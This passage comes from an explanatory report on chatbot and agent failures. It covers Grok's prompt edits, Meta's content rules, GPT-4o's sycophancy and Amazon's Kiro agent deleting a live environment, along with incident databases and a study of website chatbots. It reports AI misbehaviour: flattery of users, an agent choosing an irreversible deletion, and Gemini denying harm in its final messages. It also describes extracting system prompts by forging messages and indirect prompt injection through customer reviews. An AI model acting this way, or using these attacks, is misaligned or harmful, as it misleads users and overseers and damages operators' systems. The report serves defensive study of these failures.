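| Olive, prices, 2026 | Wrong prices for basic items | Gal inferred a weak link to live prices | Unknown | Probably configuration |

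## Case reports: instruction errors made by AI companies

If lack of training explained most configuration errors, the companies that build language models should rarely make them. They employ the people who know most about how models handle instructions, and several also run their own chatbots. Their failure rate can't be compared with that of shops and city governments, because nobody knows how many instructions either group has written without trouble, and a fault in a chatbot with millions of users is more likely to make the news. But their cases can show which kinds of errors experts still make.

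### Grok in February and May 2025

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which replies to users publicly on Musk's social network, X. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI left open to inspection, telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed an employee had added the line without asking for approval, and that xAI removed it. The employee had previously worked at OpenAI. According to eWeek, Babuschkin said the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help", and that code reviewers had missed the change. The Decoder (2025) quoted him as calling the change "obviously not in line with our values".

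The line was short and clear, and Grok followed it as intended. It counts as a configuration error only because, by Babuschkin's account, the company did not want it. The failure was in change control, the rules on who may alter a live system and who must approve the change. Training in how to write prompts would not have prevented it.

Someone at xAI changed the prompt again at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Newsday (2025) reported that Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photograph from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers.

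In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Someone had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. The company promised more checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.

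The May edit was deliberate, but it probably also contained a mistake. Golbeck noticed that the replies made nearly identical points, whereas chatbot answers normally vary. She concluded that someone had "hard-coded" a response and done it badly, so that it appeared far more often than intended. She had not seen the instruction, and xAI did not disclose its wording, but her explanation fits the replies. Someone who wanted to push a political message would be unlikely to put it in a reply about a dog show. If she is right, someone at an AI company made the basic error of failing to limit when an instruction applied.

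The company did not name the person responsible. Platformer noted that people had long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants altered Grok's answers for political reasons, and the May replies echoed views that Musk had posted. No published evidence shows that he or any other executive ordered the edit. If one had, the chatbot would have been doing what its deployer wanted, so only the instruction's excessive reach would be a configuration error as this report uses the term.

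### Grok in July 2025

In the third and worst episode, on 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks, some of them unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to an "upstream code path" the night before had unintentionally brought deprecated instructions back into use. In other words, the software that assembled Grok's input had started adding old text that should have been retired. The update was live for 16 hours.

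To find out which lines mattered, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what changes. It blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging the user over its core values and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

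Grok's instruction to reflect a post's tone is a vague rule that any shop owner might write. It works well when the customer is polite, but its author probably did not consider replies to a Nazi. Grok's developers thus made an ordinary specification error, and a second error, in change control, put the faulty text back into service. Woolworths had a similar problem with Olive's old birthday scripts.

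The ablations tested the effect of changing the instructions but not the model, so they leave open how much the model contributed. xAI also published its conclusion without the results behind it. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, relayed Ian Bicking's objection that it was credulous to blame a system prompt, since a small change of prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. Bicking argued that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, xAI must have been less strict about model safety than its competitors. He offered no experimental evidence, but anyone with the full instructions could test his argument by giving them to several models. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, likewise concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably contributed.

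Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds more like a flaw in the model. But Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, later told members of Congress that the posts came "not from the underlying Grok language model itself" but from the unintended update, according to Jewish Insider. Both probably contributed, though there is better evidence for the configuration than for the model.

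Publishing Grok's prompts did not help outsiders much in finding the cause of July's antisemitic posts. A few days before the posts, xAI had added a line to its public instructions telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Willison first guessed that this line and a neighbouring one were to blame. He later found that the text quoted in xAI's explanation had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI updated that collection by hand, so outsiders could review only the instructions it had added there. Willison recommended automating the updates.

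A test before release might have missed the problem too. Rosen, Lankford and colleagues (2025), a group of senators and representatives, asked xAI whether its evaluations before the updates of 14 May and 4 July had shown any signs of antisemitism. If xAI's account is correct, however, the harmful lines took effect on 7 July, so any test before 4 July would have examined a version of Grok without them.

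### Meta's content rules

In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors building and training Meta's chatbots. It permitted the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

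These rules guided the people who trained and assessed the model and were not a system prompt, so their effects would largely have become part of the model itself. A deployer building on such a model would see the result as a model flaw, although it began as a badly chosen rule in a written policy.

Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* explains that the standards banned describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable but allowed compliments on a child's attractiveness, and gave sample sentences for both. This detail makes the error hard to blame on vague drafting; somebody had considered the question closely and drawn the line in the wrong place. The standards similarly prohibited hate speech in general but made an exception for statements demeaning people on the basis of protected characteristics, which allowed a chatbot to argue that Black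 people are less intelligent than white people.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the examples about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta's policies prohibited content that sexualises children. If so, Meta had two sets of rules that contradicted each other, and approval by three departments had not exposed the conflict. Stone also said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had pointed out, and the company declined to share the new version.

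According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. They set the limit of what Meta would tolerate, which may be why reviewers approved examples that none of them would have recommended. This is speculation, since Meta has not explained how the approval worked. The approvals show that legal and technical expertise was available, and the failure appears to have been poor judgement about what to allow.

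### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to training rather than to the system prompt, although the company's first repair was to change that prompt.

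After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it further with reward signals, which score its answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. This training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and how much each signal counts shapes the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The newsletter Interconnects stresses that OpenAI released new model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and did not merely edit the prompt.

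OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which it said quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous model, which took about 24 hours. By the counterfactual test, a different model would have prevented the failure, and a different prompt would have prevented part of it. But the fact that changing the prompt helped does not mean that the original prompt caused the problem.

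Changing a prompt is usually the quickest repair, whatever caused the fault. A week after the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI changed the prompt of its new model, Grok 4, to address two faults. When users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said. When they asked for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. xAI added instructions telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and to distrust outside sources about its identity. Willison noted that the company later added "even when asked" to one of these instructions, so the model's own developers apparently had to revise their wording.

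Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. It released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The case belongs with the model flaws, but it shares a feature with the instruction errors at xAI. In both, experts specified a goal that sounded harmless, whether pleasing users or engaging them, and the model pursued it at the expense of more important goals.

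### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

xAI and OpenAI at least explained their failures in some detail. At Amazon, the company and its critics agreed on much of what had happened but not on what to call it. The dispute concerned Kiro, which is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run code on an engineer's behalf. It is not a customer-service chatbot, but the same question of permissions arises whenever a chatbot can use tools.

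In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the AI agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption to a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, in December 2025. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let the agent make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that such tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers had not needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

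Amazon replied that this was "user error, not AI error". It said that Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. In a public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "misconfigured access controls" and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It described the event as brief and limited to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of its 39 geographic regions. It also said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

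The two sides also disagreed about which part of Amazon a second incident had affected. The newspaper's sources said that another Amazon AI tool had been central to an earlier disruption. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in the company.

By the counterfactual test, both the access configuration and the agent's behaviour caused the December interruption. Narrower permissions or a compulsory second approval would have stopped the deletion, as Amazon maintains, but so would a less destructive choice of repair by the agent. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but Amazon's rebuttal does not discuss whether a competent engineer would have chosen to. An ordinary script deletes an environment only when somebody has written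 it to do so, whereas Kiro, by the newspaper's account, chose the deletion itself. OWASP calls this excessive agency. The people who configured the access were professionals at one of the world's largest cloud companies.

A similar argument about Amazon's shopping site followed in March. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) described four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. A briefing note for an internal meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a recent run of incidents, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The note also mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". Roytburg cited a Financial Times report that someone had deleted the reference to AI-assisted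 changes before the meeting.

Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. It also denied a report that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers using AI. Fortune (2026) had described an internal email proposing that senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

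Amazon's description contains several possible points of failure. Somebody left the wiki out of date, the tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, the engineer trusted the tool, and the surrounding systems did not contain the damage. The outdated page is the same kind of error as the kitchenware shop's old returns policy. The model may have repeated the page accurately or added its own mistake. Calling the incident "user error" attributes it to the engineer, who may have been least able to see that the advice came from an old page.

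### Who benefits from each explanation

Amazon uses Kiro internally and also sells it to cloud customers, which, as GeekWire pointed out, makes stories about outages caused by AI particularly unwelcome. A report that the agent deleted a live system could cost Amazon sales. A report of a misconfigured role is less damaging, because customers can tell themselves that they would configure theirs properly. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, could not recall AWS ever demanding a newspaper correction over a routine outage. He argued that Amazon had protected the reputation of its AI at the expense of its engineers. Quinn writes as a critic and admits that he has not used Kiro at scale, so his argument is better evidence of Amazon's motive than of what caused the interruption.

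The employees who spoke to the newspaper had their own reasons to blame the tool. Some doubted its usefulness, and Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. An engineer who was told to use an agent and then blamed for what it did would want the agent's role on record.

A model provider generally benefits when the public blames a chatbot's settings rather than its model. By blaming an employee or old code, xAI protected the reputation of its model, which it also sells to other developers. Those customers can accept that a faulty instruction has been removed, but a model that is easily pushed into praising Hitler would cause the same problem in their own products. OpenAI also placed responsibility outside its model when it suspended the maker of the Kumma teddy bear for breaking its policies.

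Deployers usually gain from blaming a failure on the model rather than on their instructions. If the model malfunctioned, their staff are not at fault for writing a bad instruction or forgetting to test one, and the supplier may owe them a remedy. Air Canada went further when it argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. A vendor can blame either the provider's model or the customer's settings.

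A company's explanation can be true even when it serves the company's interests, but statements against those interests deserve more weight. OpenAI blamed its own training and admitted that it had overruled its testers' doubts, although it could have blamed a prompt it had already changed. It could hardly have blamed anyone else, since it had built and deployed the model itself. Amazon's admission that its tool gave bad advice likewise deserves more weight than its conclusion that AI had nothing to do with the outage.

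## Incident counts: what databases and outage records can say about frequency

A company's explanation of one failure may be self-serving, and even a true one does not show how common that kind of failure is. Several research groups have tried to count causes across hundreds of AI failures. Some classified public reports of harm, while others used engineers' and users' records of technical faults, most of which were outages and crashes.

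### Causes coded from public reports

The AI Incident Database collects reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Anyone can submit a report. By the end of April 2026, the database's numbering had reached incident 1470, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026).

One of the database's coding schemes, Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), covers technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) introduced it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* and warned that outsiders seldom know exactly what caused an incident. Coders therefore mark each cause as "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page lists the five most frequent labels of each type. "Generalization failure" leads the known causes with 68 incidents, followed by "unsafe exposure or access" with 47, and "limited dataset" leads the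 potential causes with 26. Neither list includes faulty prompts. The scheme's data on chatbots are also limited so far, with only 18 incidents labelled as having a chatbot as a known purpose, compared with 37 for autonomous driving. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that nobody had applied any of the database's schemes to all of its incidents.

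A second scheme, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, classifies incidents by whether AI or humans caused them, but its definitions make the resulting figures useless for separating configuration errors from model flaws. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page attributes 699 of 988 coded incidents (71%) mainly to AI, 281 (28%) to humans and 8 to something else. An incident counts as "AI" when it arises from something the system did, such as generating harmful content. If the owner of the kitchenware shop forgot to forbid discounts and the chatbot offered one, a coder could reasonably choose "AI", because the chatbot produced the offer. "Human" covers poor choices of training data, malicious design and improper use, so it groups a model provider's engineers with fraudsters.

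The share of incidents attributed to humans rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Much of the increase probably comes from people making deepfakes rather than from human error. The share of intentional incidents also rose, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of all reports.

A language model assigns these codes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of eight models against two experts on ten incidents. On the causal categories, every model agreed with the experts' final verdict more often than the experts had initially agreed with each other. The experts had to rely on the same reports as the models and ignore anything else they knew, so the test measured how consistently people and models read a report and could not show whether the report was right about the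 cause. Ten incidents is a small sample even for measuring consistency.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, hand-coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and the similar AIAAIC collection. They could assign several of 14 "failure modes" to each incident. Malicious use was the most common, with 198 incidents. There were 56 incidents of hallucination, 36 of failure to comply with the norms of the context, 19 of weakness against adversarial prompts, and 13 of failure of safety guardrails. The scheme has no code for a deployer's configuration error. A sales chatbot that wrote computer programs might be coded under contextual norms, adversarial prompts or "unanticipated use" (6 incidents), depending on how the coders read the story.

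*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, November 2026) provides a more relevant count. It covers 253 incidents involving AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use. Language models did most of the searching and classifying, and a researcher who checked 30 incidents agreed with the assigned cause in all of them. Of the 199 incidents that met the study's criteria, 82 came from untrusted instructions, the cause behind prompt injection. Another 27, or 14%, came from "unchecked authority", meaning that the agent could take a high-impact action without the confirmation, limit or narrower scope that a human process would require. This is much the same as the excessive permissions OWASP describes.

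Configuration's true share may be higher than 14%. When a report named several causes, the coders chose the one closest to the agent's decision, so an incident in which an agent deleted the wrong database was coded as "wrong target" even if the agent's task was unclear. Most of these agents wrote code or did office work. Only 5 of the 199 incidents involved customer-facing agents, far too few to give meaningful percentages.

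### Outages and crashes

Investigators inside a company can see logs and settings that news reports don't include. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. For their analysis of causes, the researchers selected high-severity incidents for which engineers had written a detailed root-cause analysis. Company policy kept them from publishing the number of incidents, so they gave only percentages. Infrastructure problems caused 27.2% of these incidents, configuration 24.5%, software bugs 21.5%, customers' incorrect use of the service 14.1%, and operating errors, such as using expired credentials, 12.7%.

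Microsoft's own staff made most of the configuration errors in this study. In one example, engineers doing maintenance set up far fewer copies of a model than the service needed, and performance suffered. A deployer's mistakes would fall under incorrect use by customers, but the study's example of that category is a badly constructed query that overloaded a processor. Few of the incidents involved harmful answers. About half involved slow or unreliable service, and 35.7% were failed deployments. The remaining 14.5% involved invalid output, including 3.8% in which a filter let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

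As with GPT-4o's flattery, the first fix often did not match the cause. Software bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, because they had quicker options such as rolling back to an earlier version.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, studied failures reported by people who run open models on their own computers. They confirmed 705 failures among 5,302 issues posted on the GitHub pages of DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen, and 61% of those failures were crashes. Problems in the computing environment, such as incompatible software versions, caused about 45% of the failures, and users' configuration and usage errors caused about 25%. The configuration errors were typically wrong technical parameters, such as the maximum length of text the model may process. A vague system prompt is a different kind of error, and users would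 be less likely to report it to a model's developers as a bug.

In 239 of the failures, the model ran but produced wrong output. Configuration and usage errors caused 70 of these (29%), environment problems 69, software defects 63 and data problems 37. So configuration matters about as much for wrong output as for crashes. But in 140 of the 239 cases the output was meaningless or repetitive text, which a shop owner would notice at once, unlike an invented refund policy. Only 15 were failures to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main reliability problems do not come from flaws in the models, but none of their main categories covers a properly installed model that gives a false answer.

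| Count | Sample | What it mostly counts | Where a deployer's configuration error might appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMF codes, AI Incident Database | Part of the database | Harm or near harm from all kinds of AI | Not among the most frequent labels |
| MIT codes, AI Incident Database | 988 incidents | Harm or near harm from all kinds of AI | "AI" or "human" |
| Li and colleagues | 499 incidents | Harm from generative AI, especially malicious use | Contextual norms (36), adversarial prompts (19) or unanticipated use (6) |
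| Wang and colleagues | 199 incidents | Harmful actions by agents, and attacks that researchers demonstrated | Unchecked authority (14%) |
| Chen and colleagues | High-severity incidents, number withheld | Outages and slow service | Customers' incorrect use (14.1%) |
| Yu and colleagues | 705 failures | Crashes | User configuration and usage (about 25%) |

### Why public collections cannot give a rate

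Public incident collections can't give a failure rate because they don't record how many conversations took place in which a chatbot could have failed. Their counts can therefore mislead. Suppose that non-specialists configured 90% of all chatbots and that their chatbots accounted for 80% of reported failures. Both figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Specialists would then account for 20% of the failures with only 10% of the chatbots, so their failure rate per chatbot would be 2.25 times that of non-specialists.

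Organisations that have a denominator can still disagree about it, as New York City and its auditors did, and the number of failures is uncertain too. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a failure once or many times when it recurs or affects many deployments of one model. The AI Incident Database treats the $1 Tahoe as a single incident, although Fullpath had supplied its chatbot to several hundred dealers. One bad default template would look like a rare mistake if counted by vendor, or like carelessness by hundreds of site owners if counted by website.

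Reporters and the public also notice some failures more than others. A chatbot that swears at a customer makes a good story, but a customer who gets the wrong deadline for a return may never find out. Li and colleagues suspect that sensational and easily understood harms are overreported, and that problems with safety guardrails are underreported because companies need not disclose what they find in testing. The mix of causes can also depend heavily on who does the reporting. In figures from Wang and colleagues, prompt injections made up 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, but only 2 of the 72 incidents that did harm in the real world. Of those 72 incidents, 62 had no attacker.

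Even a well-known incident may have too little evidence to classify its cause. The Autopian admitted that it could not prove Fullpath's chatbot had given visitors largely unrestricted access to ChatGPT. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found that AI developers and the organisations adopting their systems rarely disclose their internal processes.

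Coders then have to rely on what companies choose to announce. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to AI incidents in a set of 9,705 database entries, each represented by one news article. They added a category for avoidance and denial to an existing list of responses that covered only ways of reducing risk. The theory of crisis communication they draw on treats scapegoating as a form of denial, so a count that accepts each company's explanation will include some incidents blamed on scapegoats.

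### What an incident report would need to contain

Wang and colleagues found out what was missing from incident reports by trying to reconstruct the incidents. They built 108 offline simulations, each based on a published report, and nearly all had a matching version without the cause given in the report. Comparing the two versions is close to an experimental form of the counterfactual test. Five recent models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions when that cause was present and in at most 1% when it was absent.

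In 51 of the simulations, none of the five models did harm at first. Eleven of these needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the chat window displays images. The researchers note that reports seldom give the model and its version, the system prompt, the surrounding software, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Asking the AI system what happened is a poor substitute, because in 77 of 136 harmful sessions the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

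Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations log inputs, outputs, model versions and configuration parameters, and keep a dated record of every change to the model, its safety layers and its access to tools. DPD would need such a record to show which part of its system update made the chatbot swear. Their proposed report form lets the reporter select several suspected causes, including the model, the deployment context and "unknown". It also has a field for the deployment configuration, which mentions the system's autonomy and its connections to other software but not the system prompt. A report on a chatbot would also need to include the exact prompt and the documents retrieved.

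Official forms vary in how much information they require about causes. Sidhu and colleagues report that the European Commission's template initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves definitive root causes for a final report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU had not yet described how root-cause analysis should work. The OECD's framework separates direct causes from contributing factors and includes human error as a category.

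Better forms would still miss most chatbot failures. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights, so a chatbot that wrote a rude poem about a parcel company would not have to be reported. More detailed logs also have a drawback, since they preserve conversations that users may have expected to remain private.

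### Bounds on the share of configuration errors

Even when many causes are unknown, a simple calculation can show how far the missing information matters. Let *n* be the number of cases, *k* the number in which configuration is shown to have contributed, and *u* the number in which its role is unknown. The share *p* of cases involving configuration then lies within these bounds:

*k*/*n* ≤ *p* ≤ (*k* + *u*)/*n*

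The lower bound assumes that configuration contributed to none of the unknown cases, and the upper bound assumes that it contributed to all of them.

The 19 failures already described are an example. Twelve involved chatbots run by businesses, public bodies and a charity. The other seven occurred at technology companies: three episodes with Grok, Meta's content rules, GPT-4o's flattery, the Kiro outage and the bad advice from Amazon's outdated wiki.

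Suppose an incident counts as a configuration error only if the company responsible for the settings, or someone else who had seen them, confirmed it. Then *k* = 8: both Tessa failures, Olive's scripts, the three Grok episodes and the two Amazon incidents. Meta's rules and GPT-4o's flattery worked through training, so they don't count. The other nine are unknown, though five probably involved configuration. The share of incidents caused by configuration errors is therefore between 8/19 (42%) and 17/19 (89%).

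Other reasonable ways of counting give different bounds:

| Cases and rule | *n* | *k* | *u* | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures, confirmed causes only | 19 | 8 | 9 | 42% to 89% |
| All failures, "probably" accepted as shown | 19 | 13 | 4 | 68% to 89% |
| One entry per chatbot or tool, confirmed causes only | 14 | 5 | 7 | 36% to 86% |
| The twelve failures outside the technology companies, confirmed causes only | 12 | 3 | 9 | 25% to 100% |

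The last upper bound is 100% because nothing published rules out a configuration error in any of the twelve cases. Ruling one out is hard because an extra instruction or filter might have stopped almost any bad answer. Better reporting would therefore tend to raise the lower bound more than it lowered the upper one.

These ranges don't estimate how often configuration causes chatbot failures in general, because the 19 cases were chosen for being famous. The bounds allow only for missing information about those cases, not for unreported failures. For the narrower claim that non-specialists made the errors, the lower bound is zero, because nobody has published evidence in any of the 19 cases that the person responsible for a faulty setting lacked training in machine learning or security.

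## Measurements of live website chatbots and experiments on their settings

Researchers can avoid the bias toward famous failures by starting from a list of websites and examining the chatbots they find there. Kaya and colleagues did this for organisations that use low-cost plugins, first looking at how site owners had set up their chatbots and then testing copies of the common set-ups in a laboratory.

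### Ten thousand websites

The researchers searched for chatbot plugins for WordPress, the most widely used system for building websites, and kept 7 of the 116 results. They dropped plugins that hardly anyone had installed or that did something other than run a customisable chatbot. They then added ten commercial plugins that work on any site. The researchers left out Zendesk, Intercom and similar platforms for large companies because they judged these less prone to the problems they were studying, so their results describe cheaper products.

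Each plugin leaves a recognisable trace in a web page's code. Kaya and colleagues searched for these traces in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 10,417 websites using the plugins in August 2024 and 17,474 by April 2025. Only 7.5% of the 2024 group ranked among the million most popular sites, but the websites included those of local governments, universities, charities and international airports.

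To check whether the chatbots found in site code worked, the researchers visited 200 of the sites, chosen at random, in September 2024. They saw a chatbot on 162 and got an answer from 125. Plugins that require the owner to open an account with the model provider and pay it directly failed to answer on 30 of the 69 sites where they were visible (43%). Thirteen of those 30 sites had run out of OpenAI quota, two were set to a model that the provider had retired, and two had no model selected. Plugins that send everything through the vendor's servers failed on 7 of 93 sites (8%).

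The gap suggests that owners make more errors when they manage more of the technology themselves. Kaya and colleagues think that many owners lack the expertise or the resources. But an empty account may also mean that the owner lost interest in the chatbot, and owners who pay for a vendor's subscription may be more motivated to keep theirs running. These configuration errors are hardly safety failures, because a chatbot that doesn't answer can't give customers false information.

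### Most owners keep the template

Kaya and colleagues collected system prompts from live sites by using the weakness that lets a visitor forge earlier messages in a conversation. They tried it on 300 randomly chosen sites that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the prompt without forged messages worked on 1% of the sites, but forging messages recovered prompts from 219 (73%). They had no originals for comparison, so they counted any answer with at least three sentences resembling instructions to a chatbot as a recovered prompt.

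The 81 chatbots that kept their prompts secret might have had more careful owners, in which case the sample would make owners look less careful than they are. The laboratory tests suggest that this bias is small, because forged messages made strict prompts leak about as often as weak ones.

Few owners had written much of their prompt themselves. Of the 219 prompts, 31% were exact copies of the vendor's default templates, and in all 76% contained more than four-fifths of a template's wording. The usual changes were a name for the chatbot, a description of the business, a tone of voice, or a request for the visitor's contact details. About 5% of the prompts told the chatbot to collect personal information such as names. That information also goes to the vendor and the model provider, which may break privacy law. Kaya and colleagues doubt that owners can easily foresee this.

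Nearly all the prompts (97% in the study's main text, about 96% in its appendix) told the chatbot to decline questions outside its purpose. Kaya and colleagues conclude that owners deliberately limit their chatbots to prevent abuse and control costs. The figure is weak evidence that the limits are deliberate, because all the vendor's templates contain such a rule, so even an owner who never opened the settings would have it. Still, the most obvious configuration error, forgetting to restrict the chatbot to the business's own affairs, was rare on these sites.

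The templates differ in how firmly they state the rule. The most common accounts for 36% of the prompts. It is a few lines long and tells a support agent to refuse any question that isn't about the supplied information. Another 33% follow a longer template with numbered constraints, including one against tasks unrelated to the chatbot's role. Most of the remaining prompts follow a short template that has the chatbot speak as if it were a document. The templates' shares add up to 100% even though about a quarter of the prompts were not close copies of any template, so the researchers apparently counted each prompt under the template it most resembled.

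If a template is weak, the error is mainly the vendor's. The owner contributed by trusting the text that came with the product, much as people trust a router's factory settings.

### Customer reviews in the chatbot's documents

Fifteen of the 17 plugins can scrape a website for information, and in tests their scrapers collected all visible text, including customers' comments. Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin to check whether this happens on real sites. Customers could post reviews or comments at 41 of the shops, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops about customers' complaints, and 13 replied with details that could only have come from reviews.

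The chatbots of 13% of all the shops, or 36% of those that displayed reviews, were open to indirect prompt injection. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss customers. The researchers planted nothing on the sites and did not report finding any malicious reviews there, so the figure measures how many shops could be attacked this way, not how often such attacks happen.

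Some owners may want their chatbot to know what customers think of a product. But they could not easily let it read reviews while marking them as written by strangers, because the plugins did not separate customers' text from the site's own. Most of the plugins also did not show the retrieved text in the owner's dashboard. A vendor could separate the text fairly cheaply. Kaya and colleagues built a program that uses a language model to find the parts of a page that customers wrote, for about $0.05 per page. On ten shopping sites, it found the right parts and raised one false alarm.

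Owners have begun to connect their chatbots to tools, which can let them do more damage than chatbots that only talk. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025. By April, about 7,600 sites used the plugin, and 144 of their chatbots had at least one tool. The most common were web search (43), appointment booking (40) and notifications in the workplace messaging service Slack (10), and 42 chatbots had tools that the owners had defined themselves, for jobs such as tracking orders.

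### Three prompts and eleven models

To measure how much these settings matter, the researchers simulated a chatbot for a reusable water bottle shop, using 35 product pages from a real shop. They wrote three system prompts. The weak one was based on the most common template, and the stricter one on the template with numbered constraints. The strictest added an explicit ban on programming. They combined the prompts with 11 models, five from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and three from Google.

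In the first test, an outsider tried to get the sales assistant to write a short computer program. The program was harmless and represented any unrelated work that strangers might get done at a shop's expense. The request was sent as an ordinary visitor's message, alongside a forged message from the chatbot, or alongside a forged system message, which only the OpenAI models accept. The forgeries work only if the vendor's plugin fails to check the conversation record. The researchers ran every combination ten times.

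The table gives the average number of successful attempts out of ten.

| How the request arrived | Weak prompt | Stricter prompt | Programming banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a forged system message (5 models) | 9.8 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| With a forged chatbot message (11 models) | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| As an ordinary visitor's message (11 models) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Better wording cut the misuse by about three-quarters when the plugin flaw was present. With ordinary messages there was little misuse, and even the general rule against unrelated tasks was enough to stop it.

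The study's text puts the success rate for ordinary messages under the weak prompt at about 20%, but its results table shows 11 successes in 110 runs, or 10%. Ten were against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and one was against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The higher figure may be the share of models rather than runs, since two of the 11 models (18%) failed at least once. The other nine models had no failures of this kind, even with the weak prompt.

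It is also unclear how closely the weak prompt matches those on real sites. It is based on a template with a rule to refuse unrelated questions, but Kaya and colleagues describe their version as lacking strict limits on unrelated tasks. If they dropped the rule, the experiment overstates the risk for the roughly one-third of sites that follow this template. If they kept it, the rule did little to stop an attacker who could forge messages.

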